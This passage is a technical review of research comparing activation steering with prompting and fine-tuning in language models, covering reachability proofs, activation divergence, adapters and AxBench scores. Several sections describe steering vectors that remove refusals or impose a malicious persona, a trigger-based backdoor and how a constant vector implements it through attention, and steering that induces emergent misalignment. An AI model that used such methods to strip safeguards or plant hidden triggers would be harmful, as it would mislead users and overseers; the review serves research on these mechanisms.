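Mishra and colleagues tested the claim with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations at one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. A prompt of N tokens takes at most N|V| tries, where |V| is the vocabulary size.

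Mishra and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B with two steering vectors, using ten prompts for each vector. One vector made the models stop refusing requests, and the other gave them a malicious persona. The algorithm recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it found no match for even the first token of any prompt in any model. When it had to choose the nearest token at each step, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, which produced ordinary, unsteered answers.

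The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it seems. SipIt assumes a text of the same length, so at the first position it compares the steered activation with only |V| candidates, one for each token in the vocabulary. A system prompt before the query would also move the activation at the query's first token away from all of these candidates. SipIt would then fail in the same way if it were given only the activations at the query's tokens, even though a text had produced them.

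In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 worked examples before a query, each showing a request and a steered model's answer to it. They then measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones at the query and answer tokens. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew with the number of examples. Yet with 32 or 64 examples, the model began to answer requests it had refused, much as it did under steering. In the other two models, the distance changed less, but examples never brought the activations close to the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering achieve similar results in different ways.

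The distance they measured can't fully support this conclusion. Let δ be the shift that the examples cause, δ_v its component along the steering vector, and δ_⊥ the rest. At the layer where steering adds m·v, the squared distance is

(m‖v‖ − δ_v)² + ‖δ_⊥‖²

Suppose steering adds (2, 0) and the examples add (2, 3). The examples reproduce the steering shift, but the distance to the steered state rises from 2 without examples to 3 with them. Sixty-four examples also change the topic, the format and the position of every token, so δ_⊥ should be large. The experiment shows that examples do many things that steering doesn't, but they may still produce the steering shift as well. Measuring the shift along v separately would help to settle whether they do.

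In preliminary tests, Mishra and colleagues tried an automatic prompt optimiser and trained prefixes of up to 15 vectors, and neither reproduced the steered activations. They also put a steered answer in Llama 3.2 1B's prompt and instructed the model to copy it. In this artificial setup, the model copied the text word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

### How strict the standard is

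The theorem about different prompts is a problem for anyone who counts two interventions as equivalent only if they produce exactly the same activation. It implies that "Answer in German" and "Please answer in German" almost surely never produce the same activation, so by this test no two prompts would be equivalent either. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as an ordinary steering vector would also put the model in a state that no prompt can produce.

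It would be more informative to know whether some prompt produces an activation close to the steered one, but Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work. Counting prompts doesn't settle this. For a model with 2,048-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, dividing the range of each coordinate into ten intervals gives 10^2048 cells. There are more prompts than that at a length of just over 400 tokens. Whether any of them produces an activation near a given steered one depends on how the model distributes the prompts' activations across the space, which the proof doesn't cover.

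The proof also doesn't cover rounding, because it assumes exact real numbers. If each coordinate is a 16-bit number, a 2,048-dimensional activation can take at most 2^32768 values, or about 10^9864. There are more possible prompts of 1,932 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation at any given layer and position. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues therefore can't strictly hold for long prompts on such hardware.

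In practice, coincidences still seem to be rare. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models whose weights they had rounded to four or eight bits, and Mishra and colleagues obtained similar results with a 4-bit version of Llama. But because precision is limited, the same text can give slightly different activations when it is processed in a batch with others. Mishra and colleagues therefore accepted a token if its distance was about ten times smaller than that of the next-best token, and checked for exact matches only in runs on single inputs.

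Prompts can't reach some states because text is discrete, not because the network can't produce certain outputs. The function 2x, for example, reaches every real number if x can be any real number, but only the even numbers if x must be an integer. For this contrast, Nikolaou and colleagues cite *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025), which studies functions on continuous inputs. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input, and they report the paper's finding that the building blocks of modern networks almost always are. Mishra and colleagues point out that the theorem about steering doesn't cover soft prompts and prefixes, because these can take any real values. The prefixes Mishra and colleagues trained did fail, but another search might succeed.

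### Compatibility with the other views

Zhu and Zhu's theorem, by which steering one token can replace an extra prompt token, is compatible with these results. It concerns the output of an attention head at one later token. That output is a weighted average, and different sets of tokens can have the same average, so the head's output can exactly equal the prompted one even when no prompt produces the steered token's activation. Zhu and Zhu also solve for a vector that fits one particular query. A result that holds with probability one allows for such exceptions, and the need for a new vector at a new query agrees with what Mishra and colleagues prove about forced matches.

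Mishra and colleagues also use their result to criticize the belief-updating account of Bigelow and colleagues. They accept the account as a useful abstraction, but argue that there may be no set of examples that reproduces the internal path of a steered run. This refutes the idea that examples and steering bring the model into the same state, but the account doesn't rely on that idea. It measures belief in a concept by the log-odds w·h + k, which depend on the activation h only through its component along w. If w = (1, 0), for example, the activations (2, 0) and (2, 3) correspond to the same belief.

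Mishra and colleagues go further and describe steering as a stronger form of control than prompting, because it reaches states that no prompt can produce. But the theorem doesn't show that those states lead to any answers that prompts can't elicit.

### How far steering leaves the normal range

Other researchers have asked whether steered activations are unusual in a way that affects the model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common kinds of intervention, one of which shifts activations by a difference in means. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution, even when the model behaved as intended.

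Such a divergence can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wu = 0 for some vector u, then W(h + u) = Wh. Even if no text produces the activation h + u, that step gives the same result as it would for h. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour in ways that the experimenter's test would miss. An intervention can then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. Mishra and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from steering, and this possibility is a better reason for caution than the theorem. Harmless and pernicious divergences are hard to tell apart in practice because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

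Some of the divergence comes from moving in a straight line, as Xu and colleagues suspected. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Ordinary steering, which follows a straight line, strayed far from the curved surface fitted to natural activations. Steering along that surface gave output probabilities closer to those of unsteered runs.

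Later layers may also correct part of the divergence. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a model's layers pull activations towards "basins", the regions where natural activations lie. They drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations and fed them into middle layers. These vectors were easy to tell from natural activations because they tended to shrink where natural ones grew slightly, but their growth became more like that of natural activations as they passed through more layers.

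On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards refusal only at the first token of its response to a harmless question. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens were in the refusal basin without further steering. They also steered activations from English text towards Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. With the best fixed strength, the most probable next token was Chinese in 74.8% of cases on text from sources not used for tuning. Choosing the strength for each token so that its activation landed in the Chinese basin raised this to 77.9%. This modest gain supports the idea that the basins affect what the model does.

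If this is right, exact reachability matters even less. Suppose each later layer halved the gap between a steered activation and some prompted one. After ten layers, the gap would be about a thousandth of its original size. It would never be zero, so the theorem would hold at every layer, but the outputs would be almost identical. Finlayson and colleagues didn't measure this gap, and the basins they describe may be too broad to guarantee similar answers. Very strong steering also makes output worse, so any correction by later layers must have limits.

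### Looking for a text that does the same

The most direct test is to search for a prompt that imitates a given steering vector. In his bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) did this for a vector that makes a model answer in German. He searched for 20 tokens to append to an English prompt that would bring the activations just before the answer as close as possible to the steered ones at four layers. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at those positions produced German answers to 27 of 30 prompts, and the appended tokens did so for 26.

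The activations produced by the optimised text never matched the steered ones. When Akar optimised one text for 20 prompts together, the distance to the steered activations fell at first but levelled off after about 100 of the 250 steps. The text produced German answers to 90% of those prompts and 73.3% of 30 new ones. Akar then repeated the search, but had another language model rewrite the text into readable language halfway through. The share of new prompts answered in German rose to 96.7%, although the final distance was about the same.

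These results are good evidence that a prompt can have nearly the same effect as a steering vector without producing the same state. But in the thesis, the vector acted only on the few template tokens between the prompt and the answer, so the prompt had less to reproduce than if the vector had acted on every token. Answering in German is also an easy case, since a user can just ask for it. Vectors whose effects are hard to put into words would be a harder test.

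## Whether one fixed vector is enough to do what fine-tuning does

A weight update and a steering vector are usually different functions, but the vector can replace the update in practice if the useful part of the update's shift is nearly the same for every token. Adila and colleagues' results with one trained vector per layer already suggested this was possible. Researchers have tested the idea further by measuring how much an adapter's shift varies from token to token, and by training a vector instead of the adapter.

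### Adapters that use a single direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, did both. Out-of-context reasoning means that a fine-tuned model uses information from its training data to answer quite different questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks from earlier work:

- Risk: the model learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in scenarios that don't label the options. The test asks about its attitude to risk.
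- Functions: it learns to predict the outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name. The test asks it to describe the function.
- Locations: it learns the distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities. The test asks which city this is and poses further questions about it.
- Backdoor: it learns to choose the risky option only when the prompt contains a trigger. The test asks whether it has such a trigger.

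A LoRA update to the MLP in one well-chosen layer did at least as well on the first three tests as updates to every layer. Wang and colleagues then recorded what the single-layer update added to the MLP's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to one in absolute value, so the update used essentially one direction, although its rank of 64 allowed up to 64.

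High absolute cosine similarity doesn't show that the shift is a constant vector, because the measure ignores length and sign. The shifts v, 3v and −v would all pass the same test, so the result is equally consistent with a rank-one LoRA. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the shifts into one vector and added it for every input. For the function f(x) = 3x + 2, this worked in early layers, but the results varied more and generalised less well than those of the LoRA.

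Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the LoRA on the first three tasks. For functions and locations, however, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename's tokens. A LoRA acts at every token and has to detect the codename itself, but here the experimenters had already located it for the vector. The risk task is cleaner evidence because they always added the vector at the last token before the answer.

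Repeated training runs also produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. None of them closely resembled the obvious candidate, the activation for the real name minus the activation for the codename. Many different vectors can have the same effect, so a low similarity between a vector and an adapter's shift doesn't show that they have different effects.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

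In the backdoor task, the model should take risks only after the trigger. A single vector, always added at the last token, reached about 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, as did the LoRA, even though the task seems to need a shift that depends on the input. Both failed the out-of-context test. With either one, the model's answers about the backdoor were less accurate than the original model's.

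Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector works through attention. Adding v to the last token's activation changes its query, which raises its attention to tokens with certain keys. Suppose the trigger has such a key and a value that points towards risk. If the last token gives equal raw weights to the trigger and nine other tokens, the trigger gets 10% of its attention. A vector that multiplies the trigger's raw weight by nine raises this share to 50%, so the last token receives five times as much of the trigger's value. Without the trigger, no token has the relevant key, so little changes.

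One test of this was to replace the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. Doing so in all layers stopped the backdoor from working. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but the algebra is sound. A shift that is constant where it is added can still have effects that depend on the rest of the text, as long as the model already distinguishes the relevant cases.

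### Why narrow training produces a constant shift

According to a proposition in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), one step of gradient descent on pairs of preferred and rejected answers is equivalent to steering with a strength equal to the learning rate. However, the proof applies the gradient step directly to the activations, while training updates the weights and changes the activations only as a result.

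The difference is visible in one linear layer, Wx + b. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at training input x_i. A step with learning rate η changes the output at a new input x by

−η Σ_i g_i (x_i·x + 1)

The 1 comes from the bias and adds the same vector at every input, so the proposition is right for bias-only training. The other term comes from the matrix W and depends on how closely x resembles each training input.

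Even this term can be nearly constant. Suppose the training inputs are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and both examples require a change in the direction (0, 1). With η = 0.1, the change in W shifts the output by (0, 1.8) at every input of the form (3, t). If the second example instead requires a change in the opposite direction, the shift becomes (0, 0.2t), which is nine times smaller at t = 1 and reverses when t changes sign. So when activations share a large component, training examples that all require the same change produce something close to a steering vector, while a rule that depends on the input takes much larger weight changes to learn.

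Experiments on narrow fine-tuning fit this calculation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents. The others included models that Turner's group had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and models that play a word-guessing game. For each model, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations over 10,000 random web texts, separately at each of the first five token positions.

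The average activation differences on these texts revealed the subject of the training data, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When Minder and colleagues added one of these differences to the model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. They also gave the results to an AI agent, which could send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models and described it in detail for 30%. Without the activation differences, an agent identified the broad purpose for 39% and described it in detail for 1%, even with 50 prompts.

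The bias also contributes to what the models learned. When Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with its value in the original model, all three models tested got worse at predicting the training data. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the constant shift is a form of overfitting.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the bias considerably, even at a ratio of one to ten. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no detectable trace. Wang and colleagues also used narrow tasks, so their single directions may reflect narrow datasets more than fine-tuning in general.

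### Misalignment from an averaged shift

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task such as writing insecure code also becomes harmful in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether adding one fixed vector to a model's activations is enough to cause this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over 6,000 coding prompts. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens.

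On two sets of harmful requests, the original model gave almost no coherent harmful answers. Adding the vector raised the share of such answers in all 16 categories, and overall the steered model gave them more often than the fine-tuned model did. The steered model's answers also contained less stray code. Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice had similar effects.

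The vector can therefore stand in for the weight update here, but the comparison isn't exact. Adding three times the average shift is a stronger intervention than the fine-tuning that produced the shift. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusal, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. The benchmarks measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, but misalignment can also appear in answers to innocent questions. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan that found this, in which vectors trained to make a model write vulnerable code also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

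### Preference training

Companies usually shape a model's general conduct with much more varied data than these. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues claim in *D-STEER* (2025) that DPO also amounts to adding one vector.

Raina and colleagues start from the identity that makes the log-odds between any two next tokens, such as Yes and No, linear in the final activation h. If u₊ and u₋ are the output-matrix rows for the preferred and rejected tokens, the quickest way to favour the preferred one is to move h along u₊ − u₋. They infer that DPO shifts h in roughly the same direction for all prompts. But preferring "Sorry" to "Sure" gives a different u₊ − u₋ from preferring "Paris" to "Rome". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the identity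 implies no common direction when the tokens vary. They add that, for whole answers, the identity holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first differ.

The case that one fixed vector is enough rests on measurements. Raina and colleagues compared the final activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO and averaged the differences over held-out prompts. Most individual differences had a cosine similarity with the average in the high 0.9s. Subtracting the average from the DPO model's activations nearly restored the original model's scores for preference and safety.

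Shifts with such high similarities can still differ in ways that matter. The shifts (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they differ in their second coordinate, which may determine which of two answers the model gives. The subtraction experiment is better evidence that the common component controls the measured behaviour. It doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that DPO teaches models to behave without changing what they believe, since in Bigelow and colleagues' account, adding a vector is one way of changing a belief.

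*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* examined an earlier explanation that DPO reduces toxicity by learning an offset that avoids activating the most toxic MLP neurons. Deactivating those neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the reduction. DPO also increased the activity of neurons that counteract toxicity. The earlier explanation is therefore incomplete, but the result doesn't rule out an offset, because one constant vector could produce both effects.

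### Reasoning trained through vectors alone

Reinforcement learning on mathematics is a harder test because the model has to produce a long chain of correct steps. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) had models sample several solutions to each problem and rewarded the ones whose boxed answer was correct. They trained all the weights, a rank-4 LoRA, or one vector per layer. The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained and tested on the same collection of problems.

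| Model | Problems | Before training | All weights | One vector per layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
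| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors achieved at least 80% of the gain from full training in every row. Some of that gain is probably easy to get, because a starting score near zero suggests that the model wasn't putting its answers in the box, and a constant vector should be able to teach that. The Instruct model's results are more informative because it starts much higher, and the vectors matched or nearly matched full training on that model.

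LoRA beat the vectors in the other six rows. Sinii and colleagues infer that the vectors still fall short of full training because they can't adjust to the input, and say that LoRA always closes this gap. In the table, LoRA narrows the gap but stays one to three points below full training in all but one case. LoRA also has more trainable parameters than the vectors, so its extra accuracy need not come from adjusting to the input.

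In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5 Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For most layers, the vector clearly improved performance across six mathematics benchmarks. No single vector matched the full set of vectors with ordinary sampling, but several did when the model always chose its most probable token. The researchers therefore suspect that one vector can steer the model towards the right behaviour, but not consistently enough.

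In Qwen, a vector at the last layer achieved over half the gain from full training, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step". When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to the prompt of the untrained Qwen model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. One word of text can therefore replace much of the Qwen vector's effect, which also makes it more plausible that the training elicited a skill the model already had.

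Vectors in earlier layers work differently because later layers can turn the constant vector into a shift that depends on the text. One layer after the vector was added, the shift was still almost uniform, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. In Qwen, this similarity fell further in later layers, though it stayed above 0.3. A vector at an early layer could therefore replace fine-tuning even if fine-tuning doesn't produce a constant shift everywhere.

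### Letting the strength depend on the text

Instead of relying on later layers, one can make the shift itself depend on the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed direction d in each layer but compute its strength from the current activation:

h → h + (c·h + c₀)d

The method, called CLAS, takes its direction d from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept from activations, usually with 200 labelled prompts. Training on ten prompts with desired answers then sets c and c₀. For example, let d = (1, 0), c = (0, 2) and c₀ = 1. At the activation (3, 1) the method adds 3d, and at (3, −1) it adds −d. It can therefore steer different parts of one text in opposite directions. In a demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote two fields of a structured record with opposite sentiments and copied a third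 unchanged, which a fixed strength could not do.

Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with a fixed strength on 11 tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

| Task | Fixed strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Translating into Chinese or French | 43.3 | 65.0 |
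| Truthful answers to exam questions | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| Answering requests it would refuse | 62.0 | 80.3 |
| Summarising | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Writing code in C++ | 57.0 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

The pattern is plausible because changing sentiment, refusal or vocabulary takes roughly the same push at every token, while the push needed for translation depends on the sentence being translated. But besides ignoring context, the fixed method used one strength for all layers, chosen by trying several values, whereas CLAS trained a separate function for each layer on the desired answers. Each score also comes from only 50 test prompts per model.

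In Hsu and colleagues' tests, a fixed strength scored 42% on GSM8K, while the constant vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 87%. The setups aren't directly comparable, since Sinii and colleagues trained a vector in every layer on thousands of problems. Still, the low score probably reflects how Hsu and colleagues found their vectors and strengths more than a limit on constant vectors. In another of their comparisons, a method that used a classifier to decide when to steer did about as well as a fixed strength. Making steering depend on context doesn't help much unless training also teaches the model how to use that dependence.

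Hsu and colleagues replaced the probe's directions with random ones and trained the strengths as before. In Qwen 2.5 7B, average accuracy was 72.4% with random directions and trained strengths, 86.5% with the probe's directions, and 32.0% with random directions at a fixed strength. On six tasks, including GSM8K and translation, random directions were competitive with the probe's. The trained strengths can therefore make even an arbitrary direction useful, as well as set how much of a concept to add.

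### When steering becomes an adapter

Multiplying out the formula for CLAS gives

h → h + (dcᵀ)h + c₀d

A steering method whose strength is a linear function of the activation adds a rank-one matrix times the activation, plus a constant vector. This is a special case of ReFT. If d has length one, setting R = dᵀ, W = cᵀ + dᵀ and b = c₀ in the ReFT formula gives the same function. The method is therefore an adapter, and it differs from other adapters only in how its parameters are found.

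CLAS takes its direction from labelled prompts, so one can also use the direction to detect the concept. Averaged over layers, the probe's directions detected it with 93–97% accuracy, compared with 70–74% for the directions that a rank-one LoRA learned. CLAS also scored higher than LoRA in three of the four models on the ten tasks where Hsu and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning. However, LoRA trained only on the ten example answers, while CLAS also had the labelled prompts.

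Some methods make steering depend on the prompt in other ways. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues use features of the prompt to select which sparse-autoencoder features to adjust. They report improved scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, without changing any weights. Jafari, Xue and Salim describe their method, MetaSteer, as steering, but it trains a LoRA, a low-rank update to the query, key, value and output matrices of attention. They train it using DPO on examples that cover many concepts. The trained model receives both an instruction and a concept, and can be steered towards concepts that were absent from its training.

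On AxBench, MetaSteer scored between 1.51 and 1.62 out of 2 in six models, while prompting scored between 0.97 and 1.53. These results are good evidence that one adapter can handle many concepts, but they don't show that a shift has to depend on context, because the baseline is a prompt.

Jafari and colleagues also compared MetaSteer's average shift for each of 150 concepts with a difference-in-means vector. The two were most similar for concepts that change the whole answer, such as its language or format. They were less similar for concepts such as how to frame an argument or develop a discussion, where different parts of the text need different changes. Some constant vector might still work where the similarity is low, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, especially since Wang and colleagues found dissimilar vectors with the same effect.

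### Rules and facts that the model lacks

A constant vector is enough when every example needs a similar push, or when later layers already turn the same push into the right output for each example. This covers traits such as caution, topics such as finance, and mathematical skills that a model has but doesn't reliably use. It also covers the backdoor, because the model could already detect the trigger. The push has to vary between examples when later layers don't make the needed distinction. The two-way tasks on which extracted task vectors failed may be an example of this.

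New facts are harder to fit into one vector. In the locations task, the model already knew about Tokyo, and the vector only had to connect one codename with that knowledge. A model that had learned codenames for 50 cities would need to treat each one differently, so Wang and colleagues' method would require 50 vectors and an experimenter to choose between them. A matrix can add the right vector for each codename without the experimenter. If v_i is the vector for city i and a_i responds only to that city's codename, the matrix is Σ_i v_i a_iᵀ, and its rank can be as high as 50.

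Models fine-tuned on invented facts provide some evidence that knowledge doesn't depend on the constant part of the shift. When Minder and colleagues mixed two unrelated web texts with each training document, steering with the average difference had almost no effect beyond the baseline in any of three models. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the invented facts less well, but this loss was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. In those two models, most of what fine-tuning taught about the facts must lie in changes that depend on the text.

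## Direct comparisons of control, cost and side effects

If prompts, steering vectors and small weight updates were interchangeable in practice, the same effort would give equal control and similar side effects with any of them. Effort is hard to compare, though, because a prompt has to be written, a difference-in-means steering vector requires contrasting texts, and LoRA requires training runs.

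### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, the methods would learn from the same data and act in comparable places in the model. When Hsu and colleagues compared steering with LoRA, only the steering methods had labelled prompts. The steering methods also changed the residual stream after every block, while LoRA changed only the MLP's last matrix.

Equal tuning matters at least as much. An experimenter who tries 14 steering strengths and keeps the best should also try a similar number of prompt wordings, such as 14. LoRA has a strength to tune as well. The number of trained parameters should also be similar.

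Prompt quality is harder to equate. Developers have already trained chat models on large numbers of instructions, and a prompt draws on that training. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) remarks that this can make the comparison with prompting seem unfair. The comparison is still the relevant one in practice, because anyone choosing a method for an existing chat model already has the benefit of that training.

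Strong steering makes text worse, so a comparison of control means little unless output quality is similar. A vector that produces a trait in 90% of answers but makes half of them unreadable isn't better than a prompt that produces it in 80% and keeps them all readable.

### The AxBench ranking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) set up the comparison that most later work uses. The model must answer an ordinary instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as terms related to apple trees. The concepts are descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each concept's training data consists of 72 answers that contain the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 ordinary answers from the model under test. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the data for one concept cost less than one cent.

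A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and a single zero makes it zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested the steering methods at 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score at that strength on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to choose. Another language model wrote the prompt for each concept.

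| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| ReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
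| Trained constant vector | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

(The prompt's score differs between layers of the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts. The figures for full fine-tuning cover only 20 concepts per list.)

Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which jointly trains one vector to detect a concept and produce it, then steers by adding that vector to the model's activations. It came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model but fell far behind in the larger one, where prompting worked much better. In concept-by-concept comparisons, it beat the autoencoder features 81.8% of the time according to the paper's table, but 88.0% according to its text.

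How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered. Difference in means scored 0.942 at detecting concepts and a linear classifier scored 0.940, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the classifier's direction scored only 0.098 at steering.

Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoder features did poorly partly because of their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen found the features that best predicted the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and used those tags as the new labels. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature. In Gemma 2 9B, the relabelled features scored about as well as LoRA had on several of the forums. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher than the features.

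Jørgensen and Hansen also raise doubts about the judge. They found several answers that plainly contained the concept but scored zero for it. A small trial with students gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another, so these errors may lower all the scores without much changing how the methods rank.

### How far later methods have closed the gap

The table's ranking may reflect how the interventions were trained as well as what they can express. The trained constant vector in the last row scored almost nothing in AxBench. Four months later, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained constant vectors on the same four lists of concepts, again to make the desired answers more probable, but varied the strength at random during training and searched for good settings. These vectors averaged 0.65. The constant vector went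 from last place to just above LoRA's original score, with no change in what the intervention can express.

The paper's main proposal is the RePS objective. At positive strengths, it trains the intervention to make an answer with the concept more probable than an ordinary answer to the same instruction. It also trains for the ordinary answer to be more probable when the activation's component along the vector is removed. Every pairing of a method with an objective had the same tuning budget, 72 runs for the Gemma 2 models and 168 for the larger Gemma 3 models. This makes the comparison fairer than most, but the tuning takes much longer than the few minutes needed to compute a difference in means.

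*Steer Like the LLM* took a different route, by training the steering to imitate a prompt. Its method changes the activation at every layer by

h → h + m·max(0, w·h + b)·v

where training sets w, b and v separately for each layer. The shift has one direction per layer, but its size depends on the token, because prompts turned out to shift some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those of the same model with the prompt in place. The paper also trained constant vectors at every layer in the same way. Here are the AxBench scores of both approaches, with the RePS results for comparison:

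| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| ReFT, RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| Constant vector at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 | – | – |
| Token-dependent strength at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – |

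(The tests on the 12B and 27B models used 100 concepts and longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the smaller models.)

On the 2B and 9B models, steering has closed the gap with prompting. MetaSteer, the many-concept LoRA that Jafari and colleagues trained, has also beaten prompting on AxBench. Imitation's margin on the 9B model is small, and steering was scored at its best strength for each concept, while only one prompt was tried. On the 2B model, the steered answers contained the concept more often than the prompted ones but were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. On the 12B and 27B models, the RePS vectors remained well behind prompting.

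The method that outperformed prompting also goes beyond steering in the narrow sense. Its formula, given above, is that of an adapter with a single hidden unit plus a bias, so its result could equally count as a win for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The constant vectors at every layer are a better test of steering, and they did better than the prompt on one model and slightly worse on the other.

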